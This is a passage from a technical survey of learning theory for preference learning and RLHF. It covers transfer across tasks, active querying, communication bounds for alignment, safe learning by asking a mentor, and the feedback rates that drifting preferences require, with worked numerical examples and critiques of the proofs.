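With 5,000 tasks, the four terms of the formula add up to about 215,000 per task. But the rule for p then gives 1, so the algorithm explores all 100 features in every task, which amounts to learning each task separately. The formula falls below 100,000 only after about 21,000 tasks. With a million tasks, p is about 0.046, and the algorithm tries features in about 464,000 of the million rounds in each exploration task.

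The table also shows that transfer reduces regret by a factor of about eight with 5,000 diverse tasks, but that no reduction has been proven without the diversity assumption. Duong and colleagues suspect that some of this difference is unavoidable when nothing is assumed about the tasks. But the best known lower bound is the same with and without the assumption, at about 8,200 per task for N = 5,000, so a better algorithm may exist.

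BOSS needs no feedback once it has finished exploring a task. With a million tasks, it uses about 26,000 rounds of feedback per task on average, compared with 100,000 when each task is learned separately. Most of this feedback comes from the few exploration tasks.

### What the simulation can show

Duong and colleagues simulated 4,000 tasks of 500 rounds, with d = 10 and m = 3. A new direction appeared at tasks 1, 2,501 and 3,501. BOSS had lower regret than learning each task separately, and lower regret than their version of Qin and colleagues' method. That version explores at tasks 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time. By task 2,501 it explores only about one task in 70, so it is slow to detect a new direction.

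However, the theory requires a list of more than 10³¹ candidate subspaces for this small problem. The simulation used 100,000 random ones and, in one version, added the true subspace to the list. Without it, regret was higher, but still lower than that of the two competing methods. For d = 100 and m = 5, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so nobody could run the algorithm as stated. The learner must also know τ and an upper limit on m. It doesn't have to know N, because it can plan for 2 tasks, then 4, then 8, which increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

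### Why regret still grows with every task

The first term of the bound, Nm√τ, grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The same term appears in the lower bounds, so this growth isn't a weakness of the algorithm. Each new task has m unknown weights, and nothing in the model connects them to the weights of other tasks, so even a system that knew B perfectly would have to learn each task's weights.

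The average regret per round therefore can't fall below about m/√τ, which is 0.005 in the example, however many tasks the system has handled. Longer tasks reduce this limit. The limit applies even though preferences within each task stay fixed and B never changes.

The guarantee for BOSS levels off higher, at m√τ + d² = 15,000 per task, because of its Nd² term. Even an exploration task that spends all its rounds exploring leaves a squared error of d²/τ in its estimate, and tolerating an error of that size adds d² to the regret of every later task. This matters most for short tasks. At τ = 10,000, d√τ and d² both equal τ, so neither separate learning nor BOSS has a useful guarantee, while known features would bring the regret down to 500.

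Duong and colleagues motivate their model with recommendation systems, in which each user's session is a task. A popular assistant could easily have a million users, but few would interact with it 10,000 times. The theorem is therefore weakest when there are many users and limited interactions with each, which is also when transfer would help most.

The ellipsoidal action set is another obstacle to applying the result to language models. It lets the learner try each feature on its own in every round, and it ensures that small errors add little regret. The possible responses to a prompt don't form an ellipsoid, and they change with every prompt. Duong and colleagues leave such action sets to future work.

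### Transfer from comparisons

These linear bandit results all use numerical rewards. For comparisons, Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove how much data from old tasks a learner needs to do well on a new one. Each task follows the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, and all tasks share m features. The weights of the new task are a mixture of the weights of the N source tasks:

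θ_new = ν₁θ₁ + … + ν_N θ_N

The numbers ν measure how relevant each source task is to the new task. The learner divides half of its source comparisons among the source tasks in proportion to their relevance and the other half evenly. This takes about 100 times fewer source comparisons than even sampling if the new task is identical to one of 100 source tasks, but has no advantage if the new task is an equal mixture of all 100.

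If the relevances are unknown, the learner first estimates them from a small pilot sample that includes the new task. The number of further comparisons it needs on the new task is then proportional to m instead of d, which is 20 times fewer when m = 5 and d = 100. The pilot's size doesn't depend on the target accuracy, so the overall reduction is greatest when the target accuracy is high.

But the source comparisons also take human effort. When the relevances add up to 1, their number is proportional to m(d + N), which is 1,000 in these units for 100 source tasks. Learning the new task directly would take 100. Transfer therefore saves effort only if the source comparisons already exist or can serve many new tasks. Like diversity, the mixture assumption rules out a new task that depends on a quality absent from every source task.

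*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies the same idea to groups of people instead of tasks. It learns one set of features from everyone's comparisons and a separate weighting of those features for each group. It then trains the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. The baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, has the same goal but learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so it does poorly when a group is small.

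They tested both methods with simulated majority and minority groups. In a film review task, the majority wanted short responses and the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones. In a mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed steps. The scores below are averages for the minority.

| Minority share of the data | Film reviews: separate rewards | Film reviews: shared features | Mathematics: separate rewards | Mathematics: shared features |
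|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, it did worse than separate rewards once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This fits the idea that shared features help a group with few comparisons but can hurt one with enough data of its own, especially when the groups have little in common. But the scores for separate rewards rise and fall irregularly, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

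The theory behind the method is less convincing. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in every group's reward shrinks with the total number of comparisons, however few come from that group. This can't be right in general, because a group that has made no comparisons could have any weighting of the shared features, and other groups' answers don't reveal which. The proof treats the error as if it were the same for all groups. As in lifelong regret, a correct bound would need one term for the features, which shrinks with the total data, and another for the group's weighting, which shrinks with that group's own data.

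Neither paper bounds lifelong regret, because both learn from a given set of output pairs. BOSS's approach should extend to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. In exploration rounds, the learner could compare outputs that differ in a single direction, and in the remaining rounds it could pair the output it estimates to be best with a copy of itself. If rewards stay between −1 and 1, the curvature factor κ is at most about 10, so the rates should stay the same apart from constants. This is an unproven sketch that keeps the ellipsoid assumption.

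### Does agreement on many tasks take too much communication?

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree across many tasks. He concludes that under any method, the amount of communication must grow with the number of tasks, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. His argument for this lower bound has five premises.

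1. In each of N tasks, q agents estimate some quantity f. They agree if their estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.
2. In each task, every agent holds a private whole number that is equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ consecutive values, and f is the sum of these numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹.
3. If one agent has sent another only t bits about its number, the two agree with probability at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. They therefore need at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, which is about 6 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.
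4. Every pair of agents faces this problem, and there are about q²/2 pairs.
5. The number ranges of different tasks don't overlap, so the costs of the tasks add up.

Together they give a lower bound of order Nq² log(1/ε) bits.

The fourth premise counts the same bits several times. One agent could collect the others' numbers, add them to its own and send back the total. For 100 agents this takes 198 messages of about 14 bits, or roughly 2,800 bits per task, while counting six bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives almost 30,000. The number of bits needed in this construction grows roughly in proportion to q, not q². For one person and one assistant the difference doesn't matter.

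Only the fifth premise concerns transfer, and it isn't sufficient as stated. Suppose each agent's number in the second task is always its number in the first task plus 2ⁿ. The ranges don't overlap, but one message is enough for both tasks. For the required communication to add up across tasks, the private numbers in different tasks must be independent, which means the tasks share nothing. Nayebi has since revised the paper under a new title, so these two objections concern the earlier argument.

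Sharing structure across tasks therefore partly avoids the bound. With 100 separate weights per task, a person must convey 100,000 numbers over 1,000 tasks. With five shared features, they must convey about 500 numbers for B and five for each task, or about 5,500 in all. The total still grows with N, for the same reason that lifelong regret does.

Nayebi's more alarming claim, that agreement takes impractically long, comes from an upper bound, which shows how many messages are enough but not how many are necessary. The upper bound grows in proportion to the number of possible states of a task, which can be exponential in the length of the input, while the lower bound doesn't depend on the number of states. A linear reward avoids this growth because its 100 weights determine the reward of every possible response.

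An assistant may also not need to match people's values exactly. Picking the best of ten styles takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, however precisely people could describe how much they like each one. If new tasks always reuse one of 100 familiar weightings, identifying the right one takes fewer than seven bits. But when comparisons are noisy, even this can take many answers. A person who answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 60% of the time conveys at most about 0.03 bits per answer, so identifying the weighting would take more than 200 answers.

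## How many comparisons fixed preferences require

Regret doesn't count questions, and the usual algorithms for fixed preferences ask for a comparison in every round. Low regret doesn't require that many.

A rough calculation for finding a style at most ε worse than the best of K styles gives

queries ≈ K/ε²

With fixed preferences, an assistant could ask all of these questions once, at the start, and then always show the apparent winner. The number of questions doesn't depend on T, so the share of rounds with a question falls toward zero as T grows. InstructGPT's developers used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, which would bring ε down to about 0.018 for ten styles.

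But an adaptive learner can do better than this assistant, which asks about good and bad styles equally often and keeps asking after the winner is clear.

### Asking only when more than one answer could be best

AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, starts with a class of possible preference functions. Each function f gives a number between −1 and 1 for a prompt and two outputs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this number is the difference between the outputs' rewards. The class must contain the true function, and none of its functions may rank outputs in a cycle. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

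1. It receives a prompt and works out which functions are still consistent with past answers. To do this, it adds up the squared differences between each function's predictions and those of a forecast that it has been fitting to the answers. It keeps the function if the sum is at most β, a tolerance large enough that noise almost never eliminates the true function.
2. It lists the outputs that could be best, by taking the top output under each remaining function.
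3. If the list has one output, it shows that output and asks nothing. As long as the true function remains, this output is the best one and the round adds no regret.
4. If the list has several outputs, it picks two of them, asks which is better and updates the forecast.

If all the remaining functions rank either the terse style or the step-by-step style first, the assistant compares only these two, even if it knows little about the order of the other eight. Once every remaining function ranks the terse style first, the assistant stops asking.

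In step 4, the algorithm initially picks outputs at random from the list and keeps a running total of the regret it may have incurred. When this total reaches about √T, the algorithm begins to favour outputs that the forecast ranks highly. This keeps regret at about √T even when the best output is hard to identify.

### The gap and the eluder dimension

Two properties of the problem determine how soon AURORA can stop collecting comparisons. The first is the gap Δ, the smallest difference in reward between the best output and any other output, across all prompts. AURORA doesn't need Δ as an input. If people choose the best style over the next best 60% of the time, Δ is about 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry reward scale.

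The other is the eluder dimension d, the length of the longest sequence of questions in which each answer is still open given the earlier ones. An answer is open if two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier questions and still differ noticeably on this one. Suppose reward is a weighted sum of length and warmth. Comparing two outputs that differ only in length gives no information about the weight on warmth, so the answer to a question about warmth is still open. Once both weights are known, they determine every other comparison, so the dimension is about 2. With d weights, it is about d, up to logarithmic factors. If every prompt had its own unrelated preferences, the dimension would grow with the number of prompts and the bounds would be useless.

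Ignoring logarithms, the number of actions A and the tolerance β, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret ≲ min(√T, d/Δ)

queries ≲ min(T, d²/Δ²)

For ten styles, d is about 9. With Δ = 0.4, these formulas give a regret of about 22 and about 500 queries, however long the run is.

The gap Δ limits the number of queries. If the list contains two outputs, some remaining function ranks the wrong one first. The true function puts the best output ahead by at least Δ, while the wrong function puts it level or behind, so the two functions differ by at least Δ. Each query about that difference uses up about Δ² of the tolerance β, so after about β/Δ² queries the wrong function is no longer consistent with the answers. The eluder dimension limits how many times a new difference can appear.

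This argument gives d/Δ² rather than d²/Δ², and the proof also gives d/Δ² when the run is long enough. For shorter runs, the proof bounds the number of queries only by T, which is why the overall bound contains d² instead of d.

However, the printed bound guarantees fewer queries than rounds only for very long runs. The full query bound contains A³β³, and β is above 4,000 for Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1. With ten styles and a 60–40 lead, the guarantee requires more than 10²¹ rounds. The formulas show how the number of queries grows as the gap shrinks, but they don't predict the number for any real assistant.

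### Near ties

If the best two outputs are almost equal, the list can contain both for the whole run. Sekhari and colleagues prove that AURORA shares this weakness with every learner whose worst-case regret is of the optimal order, √(AT). Each such learner needs a number of queries proportional to T on some problem with a gap of order √(A/T). For ten options and a million rounds, √(A/T) is about 0.003.

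A learner that ignored such a small gap would lose little on this problem. But the proof also considers a second problem, identical except that one of the worse options is improved by twice the gap, which makes it the best. The learner can't tell the two problems apart until it has asked about that option roughly 1/Δ² times, and if it asks less often, its regret is too high in at least one of them. Repeating this for all A options takes about A/Δ² queries, which equals T when Δ = √(A/T).

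The result describes how the number of required queries grows, and its constants are small. For ten options and a million rounds, the printed proof shows only that at least about 260 queries are needed, and correcting two errors in its constants lowers this to a few dozen.

A more general version of the theorem covers learners that are allowed higher regret. If worst-case regret is of order √A × T^(1−b), with b between 0 and ½, some problem requires at least order T^(2b) queries. This bound equals A/ε², where ε is the average regret, which is the same rate as in the rough calculation. Asking all the questions at the start therefore achieves the best possible worst-case rate, but AURORA can stop much earlier when the gap is large.

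For a language model, a minimum gap over all prompts is implausible, because many prompts have two equally good answers. Sekhari and colleagues also prove a bound without this assumption. It depends on the number of rounds in which the best output leads by less than some threshold, and the query bound contains the square of this number. Ignoring the other factors, 1,000 near ties in a million rounds would give a bound of a million queries, or one per round. An assistant that needn't choose the better of two nearly equal answers could stop asking about them and accept a small regret each time.

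### Fewer questions for language models

AURORA's bounds also grow with the number of possible outputs, which is practically unlimited for a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this dependence, apart from logarithmic factors, by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of d features. Its algorithm, APPO, draws one response at random and picks as the second the one that might beat it by the largest margin. It requests a comparison only if the uncertainty about their difference in reward exceeds a threshold.

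With d features and a gap of Δ, setting APPO's threshold to about Δ/√d gives regret of order d²/Δ and a number of queries of order d²/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, the query formula gives 2,500 for five features and a million for 100. Unlike AURORA, APPO can only be given the right threshold if the gap is known. With a threshold of zero, APPO makes a query in every round and its regret is of order d√T.

The regret bound counts only the response the algorithm selects as good and ignores the random one. Ji and colleagues justify this by saying that users will pick the response they prefer. In rounds where it doesn't ask for a comparison, an assistant would have to show only the selected response. If users also saw a random response in every round, the usual regret, which averages over both responses, would grow in proportion to T.

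Ji and colleagues also adapted the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, ADPO, uses a person's judgment when the language model is uncertain and the model's own prediction when it isn't. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7b-beta, an open model from 2023, on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. ADPO used about half of the human judgments and scored 0.35 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO on a set of standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that many judgments in that dataset were redundant, but weaker evidence for the theorem, since fine-tuning changes the features that the theorem treats as fixed.

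Choosing more informative pairs to compare can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method for selecting such pairs to train a reward model. For Bradley–Terry preferences with bounded reward differences, the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the lower bound, though the constant depends on how large the differences can be. This result covers how accurately the rewards are learned and does not bound the regret from the outputs people see during learning.

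Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, try to avoid asking questions that a user's past choices already answer. For example, those choices may show how much clarity the user will give up for more accuracy, which can settle a new pair of responses even when a language model is still uncertain about it. Their method uses automatic scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, removes responses that are worse under every rule consistent with the user's choices, and asks about a pair that the rules rank differently. They prove that the share of questions involving a response these rules already reject goes to zero. However, the method still asks one question per round, and the proof evaluates responses by the estimated rules, not by the user's true preferences.

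Penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model can reduce the number of comparisons further. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), learning from a fixed dataset to within ε of the best value of the penalized objective takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 instead of 10,000, before multiplying by other factors. Those factors can be enormous when the penalty is weak, as in the logarithmic regret bounds for the same objective.

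### A shift after the questions stop

Suppose AURORA settles on the terse style early in the run. Halfway through the million rounds, people come to prefer the step-by-step style 60–40. The list of possible winners still contains only the terse style, so the algorithm requests no comparisons. Without new answers, neither the forecast nor the set of remaining functions changes, so the list stays the same in every later round. The assistant loses 0.1 per round for the remaining 500,000 rounds, or 50,000 in total, and this loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

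This argument is based on the algorithm's rules and is not a theorem. The example doesn't contradict Sekhari and colleagues' bounds, which assume a single preference function throughout. The rule that makes the algorithm efficient also prevents it from detecting the change, because the algorithm treats settled questions as permanently settled.

After preferences change, AURORA may not recover even if it asks new questions. An unfamiliar kind of prompt can put several outputs on the list and make the algorithm ask again. But each function's sum of squared differences can only increase, so AURORA can never restore a function it has eliminated, even if that function matches the new preferences. The algorithm may even eliminate every function, in which case its rules no longer determine what to show.

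The other methods have related problems. In APPO, each answer reduces uncertainty and nothing increases it, so once the uncertainty about a comparison is low enough, the algorithm won't query it again. ADPO would train the language model on its own outdated predictions. The method of Zhang and colleagues queries in every round, but to protect its rules from noise, it ignores any answer that every existing rule clearly contradicts, so it would also ignore answers that reflect a real reversal in preferences.

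A theorem for numerical rewards supports the general point. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* considers a policy that rarely tries some bad arm, and a change that makes this arm the best for part of the run. Under mild conditions,

(regret without the change) × (regret with the change) ≥ constant × T

A policy with regret of order log T under fixed rewards tries a suboptimal arm only a few times, so there are long stretches in which it doesn't try that arm at all. If the arm's rewards change during one of these stretches, the policy can have regret of order T/log T. For a million rounds, that is about 72,000, ignoring constants.

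Even a learner that sees a result in every round can be slow to recover from a change. The same paper simulates three arms over 10,000 rounds. One arm's chance of a reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in round 3,000 and falls back in round 5,000, while the best of the other two stays at 0.5. The standard UCB algorithm detects the rise quickly because it still has little data about that arm. After the fall, it takes a very long time to switch back because about 2,000 rounds of good results keep the arm's average high, and a learner that had stopped observing results would never switch back.

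Avoiding this requires some questions whose answers already seem certain, at a rate that depends on how fast preferences change.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Regret bounds allow any number of mistakes as long as the average loss becomes small. This makes sense for mistakes in the style of an answer, but not for actions that could cause irreparable harm. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, its chance of avoiding one for a million rounds is about e^(−1000).

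Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical system. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor's action applies in that round and the agent learns what it was. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the round, which the agent never sees. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, so they define

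regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The goal is to bring this total to zero as the planned length of the run increases. Sublinear regret isn't enough, because it only brings the average per round to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the total can't fall during a run, but it can still approach zero across separate runs of increasing length, each with its own settings.

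In general, a small number of queries can't achieve this. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof uses inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1.

1. Divide the interval into many equal sections, far more than the number of queries but far fewer than T.
2. In each section, choose one of two actions at random to be completely safe. The other has a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges of the section to its highest value in the middle.
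3. A question in one section reveals nothing about the others, so in most sections the agent has to guess.
4. Each wrong guess has only a tiny risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

With a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the highest risk can be 0.00005 per round and the average risk of a wrong action can be 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, has to guess in the other 9,000 sections. It is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

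This construction already satisfies one natural assumption, local generalization. This means that if the agent takes the action the mentor would take for a different input, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for the current input by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent can therefore learn from similar cases, but the possible mentor policies are so varied that it would need too many such cases.

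The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class. One such limit is finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of actions. For example, rules of the form "act only if the risk score is below some cutoff" have VC dimension 1. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in any small region. If an opponent can choose each input exactly, the proof instead requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter limit.

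For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It keeps a weighted, finite list of policies that approximates the whole class.
2. It asks the mentor in a random fraction of rounds and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that this policy recommends.
4. If the mentor has taken the same action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

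Random questions limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the similarity test reduces the damage when they differ, because of local generalization. If inputs have n dimensions, total regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. Regret therefore goes to zero as T grows, even though the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question also goes to zero.

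Over a million rounds, these rates give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries in one dimension, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 queries in ten dimensions. With ten dimensions, the query rate would take about 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%. The result shows that safe learning with a vanishing rate of questions is possible in principle, but the rates are far too slow for inputs as complex as prompts. A mentor's answer also reveals a complete action, which is more than a comparison provides.

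The mentor's policy must stay fixed throughout. Unlike AURORA, this algorithm keeps asking some random questions, so it would receive evidence if the mentor began to regard a familiar action as dangerous. But the similarity test ignores the age of records, so the agent could repeat that action based on an old record of the mentor taking it, until enough new answers outweighed the old ones in its list of policies.

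## The feedback rate that changing preferences require

If preferences are fixed, an assistant can stop after about K/ε² questions. If they drift, earlier answers go out of date and it has to keep asking. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) analyzes how a limit on the number of questions affects regret in this case. In its model, each arm has a mean reward between 0 and 1 that can change in every round, with a total variation of at most V_T. The learner picks one arm per round, and every pick counts toward its regret, but it sees the reward only if it spends one of its B queries.

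They prove that the best possible dynamic regret, ignoring logarithms, is of order

regret ≈ K^(1/3) V_T^(1/3) T / B^(1/3)

If B = T, the formula gives the earlier drift rate. In the running example with V_T = 1, the regret is about 21,500 with a query in every round, 46,000 with 100,000 queries, and 100,000 with 10,000 queries. Querying in one round out of ten instead of every round only about doubles the regret.

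### Restarting with fewer answers

The formula follows from the same restart calculation as the drift rate. A block of W rounds now contains only WB/T queries. A learner with n answers about K arms chooses arms that are about √(K/n) worse than the best one on average, so

regret ≈ T√(KT/(WB)) + W·V_T

The two terms are equal when W = K^(1/3) T / (B^(1/3) V_T^(2/3)). With 80,000 queries in the running example, the best block length is 50,000 rounds, so the assistant starts over 20 times and makes 4,000 queries in each block.

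Rexp3B, the simpler of Li and Li's two algorithms, works this way but needs V_T in advance. At the start of each block, it runs EXP3 and requests feedback in every round until it has used the block's share of the queries. In each remaining round, it picks one of the block's query rounds at random and repeats the choice it made there. If nothing has changed in the meantime, the remaining rounds have the same average regret as the query rounds.

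Li and Li divide the total regret into three parts:

- **Query regret** is the loss in rounds where the learner asks. It is of order K^(1/3) V_T^(1/3) B^(2/3), or about 4,000 in the example.
- **Error regret** is the loss in silent rounds because the learner has too few answers to know which arm was best when it asked.
- **Drift regret** is the loss in silent rounds because the best arm's reward has changed since then.

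The bounds on error and drift regret are both about 50,000 in the example, so nearly all the regret comes from silent rounds. This is partly because 92% of the rounds are silent.

### The price of a smaller error

Setting the average regret to ε and solving for B gives

B ≈ K·V_T / ε³

The exponent is 3 because a smaller error requires both more answers per block and more blocks. Each block needs about K/ε² answers, as with fixed preferences. Those answers stay useful only until rewards have moved by about ε, so the run needs about V_T/ε blocks. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers per block and twice as many blocks, or eight times the feedback.

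The table gives the number of queries for the running example, calculated from the rates while ignoring constants and logarithms. The column for ten shifts uses a formula explained below.

| Average regret | Fixed preferences | Ten shifts | Total variation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 2,750 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 44,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.03 | 11,000 | 122,000 | 370,000 |

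If preferences drift at a steady v per round, V_T is vT, and dividing by T gives the feedback rate:

B/T ≈ Kv / ε³

The required feedback rate does not depend on the length of the run. When v is one millionth and ε is 0.05, the assistant must ask for feedback in 8% of rounds for as long as it runs. For the same v, the formula reaches 100% at ε = 0.022, which is the lowest ε achievable under constant change.

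If preferences change with time rather than with the number of interactions, a busier assistant can ask for feedback in a smaller share of its interactions. Suppose preferences drift by 0.1 a month. The formula then requires 8,000 queries a month for ε = 0.05, which is 0.8% of a million interactions or 0.008% of a hundred million. This works only if users share preferences. If each user has separate preferences that drift this fast, each user would have to answer 8,000 questions a month.

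### Why a smarter schedule doesn't avoid the cost

Li and Li's lower bound adds a limit on queries to the design used for shifts, in which each block has a new, slightly better arm. If all arms in a block were equal, some arm would get only a small share of both the learner's choices and queries. When the environment makes this arm slightly better, the answers barely change, so the learner still chooses it rarely and incurs the gap as regret in most rounds of the block.

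Asking more queries in one block leaves the learner fewer for the others. Each additional answer in a block is worth less than the one before, so the learner does best against this environment by splitting its queries evenly. The environment can make the gap just small enough that an even share of the queries doesn't reveal it.

The constant in this bound is only about 0.01. With 80,000 queries, the printed proof uses about 250 blocks of 4,000 rounds. The good arm leads by 0.004, and the learner has about 320 queries per block to find it. The proof therefore guarantees a regret of at least 500, or 0.0005 per round. With its constants and logarithm included, the upper bound for Rexp3B is about 0.6 per round. The worst-case regret per round could therefore be between 0.0005 and 0.6, compared with the 0.05 in the table.

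This uncertainty is even larger for the number of queries, because solving for B cubes the constant. If the true regret is twice what the rate gives, the assistant needs eight times as many queries. The 80,000 figure is useful for comparing scenarios, but not for forecasting how many questions a real assistant would need.

### HYQUE

V_T is usually unknown, but Li and Li's main algorithm, HYQUE, doesn't require it. HYQUE runs trials on many time scales, as METASWIFT and ANACONDA do, and divides its queries among them.

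1. It divides time into blocks of 25, 50, 100 rounds and so on, each twice as long as the last.
2. Within a block, it starts trials of different lengths. One trial always spans the whole block. At each point where a trial of half that length could begin, one does so with probability 0.71, and for a quarter of the length the probability is 0.5. Shorter trials interrupt longer ones.
3. Each trial asks for feedback in the first 4% of its rounds and uses UCB to choose the arms. In the remaining rounds it chooses each arm as often as it did while asking. If it chose the terse style in 20 of 50 query rounds, it shows that style 40% of the time.
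4. It tests for change as answers arrive. If a finished trial earned clearly more than an earlier optimistic estimate of the best reward, some arm must have improved. If rewards are clearly below the estimates, the arms in use have probably become worse. In both cases, the algorithm discards its estimates and goes back to a block of 25 rounds.
5. If the number of queries so far falls too far behind an even pace, it turns silent rounds into query rounds.

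Step 3 reserves about half the feedback for trials on every time scale, so even a long trial begins with fresh answers. Step 5 uses more of the feedback budget when step 3 leaves too much unused.

The guarantee requires B to be well above T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds. This is because the proof relies on silences rarely lasting more than T/B^(2/3) rounds, and random trials ensure this only when B is large enough. The 80,000 queries in the example are not far above the threshold, and 10,000 would be below it.

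HYQUE's theorem also requires V_T to lie between 1/K and √B/K. Under steady drift, V_T grows in proportion to T while √B grows only as √T, so V_T eventually exceeds the upper limit. With a feedback rate of 8% and v of one millionth, this happens after 800 million rounds. The lower bound on regret and Rexp3B allow V_T up to B/K, so they cover steady drift over a run of any length. Restarting HYQUE every 100 million rounds would probably avoid its limit, since the theorem would apply to each stretch separately.

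A more practical problem is that the thresholds in the tests for change, as printed, are far too high. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, but even after a million queries the second test requires them to average more than 40 below the estimates. HYQUE would therefore never detect a change in the running example. It would still learn afresh in each new block, but the final blocks can last hundreds of thousands of rounds. Li and Li report no simulations, so there is no evidence yet of how well HYQUE would work with smaller thresholds.

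The proof also seems to have a gap. It bounds drift regret by the length of the longest stretch without a query. But when a short trial ends, the longer one resumes with choices based on its own earlier answers, which can be much older than the last query. The tests for change might limit the resulting loss, but the proof doesn't show that they do. Rexp3B's proof accounts for the age of the answers directly, so the rate seems to hold at least when V_T is known.

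### Queries per shift

For fixed rewards, Li and Li cite a bound by Efroni and colleagues (2021) of order √K·T/√B, which gives the K/ε² queries used above. If preferences shift abruptly and stay fixed in between, a learner given the times of the shifts could make K/ε² queries after each one, or 4,000 for ε = 0.05. With a shift every 100,000 rounds, the feedback rate is 4%. Halving the error requires four times the feedback instead of eight.

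Li and Li don't study shifts separately, but their lower-bound construction suggests this rate is the best possible. If we fix the number of blocks at S + 1 instead of deriving it from V_T, the same calculation gives a regret of order T√(K(S + 1)/B).

A real learner must also detect each shift. Suppose it spreads the 44,000 queries for ten shifts evenly over a million rounds, and after each shift the old favourite is 0.1 worse than the new one. Detecting a shift takes about K/0.1² = 1,000 queries, which arrive over about 23,000 rounds. This adds about 2,300 to the regret for each shift, or 0.023 per round for all ten. Smaller shifts take longer to detect but add less regret per round. Detection therefore adds to the regret without changing how the number of queries grows.

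The learner has to keep making queries to detect a change, even if none occurs. Suppose a single shift of 0.1 might come at any time in the million rounds. To keep the average loss before detection below 0.05 per round, the learner needs about 2,000 queries spread over the run. AURORA stops making these queries once it has settled on a winner, which is why it doesn't detect a later shift.

### Comparisons instead of rewards

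HYQUE and Rexp3B learn from numerical rewards rather than comparisons. No published bound seems to combine changing preferences, comparisons and a limit on queries. Li and Li review earlier work on changing bandits, including dueling bandits, and find none that limits the number of queries. For example, the learner sees the result of a comparison in every round in both *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) and Saha and Gupta's algorithms.

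But Rexp3B should be easy to adapt. At the start of each block, two copies of EXP3 could choose the two outputs to compare, as in the static algorithm. In a round without a query, the assistant could pick one of the block's comparisons at random and show one of its two outputs, also chosen at random. That round's expected regret would match the average regret of the block's query rounds, apart from the effect of drift. Like the drift rate for comparisons, this adaptation requires the general identifiability condition, which Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy.

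The lower bound should also carry over to comparisons. If the best arm beats all others by a small margin and the rest tie, only comparisons that include the best arm give information about it. Each comparison includes two arms, so this changes the bound by at most a constant factor. If both arguments hold, the feedback rate for comparisons is also of order Kv/ε³, but nobody appears to have published a proof.

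### How much of the cost comes from noise

Studying feedback that is never wrong helps separate the effect of drift from the effect of noise. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a learner that sees one random input per round and predicts which of two labels it has. A rule from a known class determines the correct label, and the rule can change a little each round. After predicting, the learner can ask for the correct label and always receives it. For preferences, an input would be a pair of outputs, and the label would indicate which one most people prefer.

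Let v now be the largest share of inputs whose right label can change in one round, and let d be the VC dimension of the class. A rule that fits the last m labels has an error of about d/m from limited data and vm from drift. The sum is smallest when m is √(d/v), which gives

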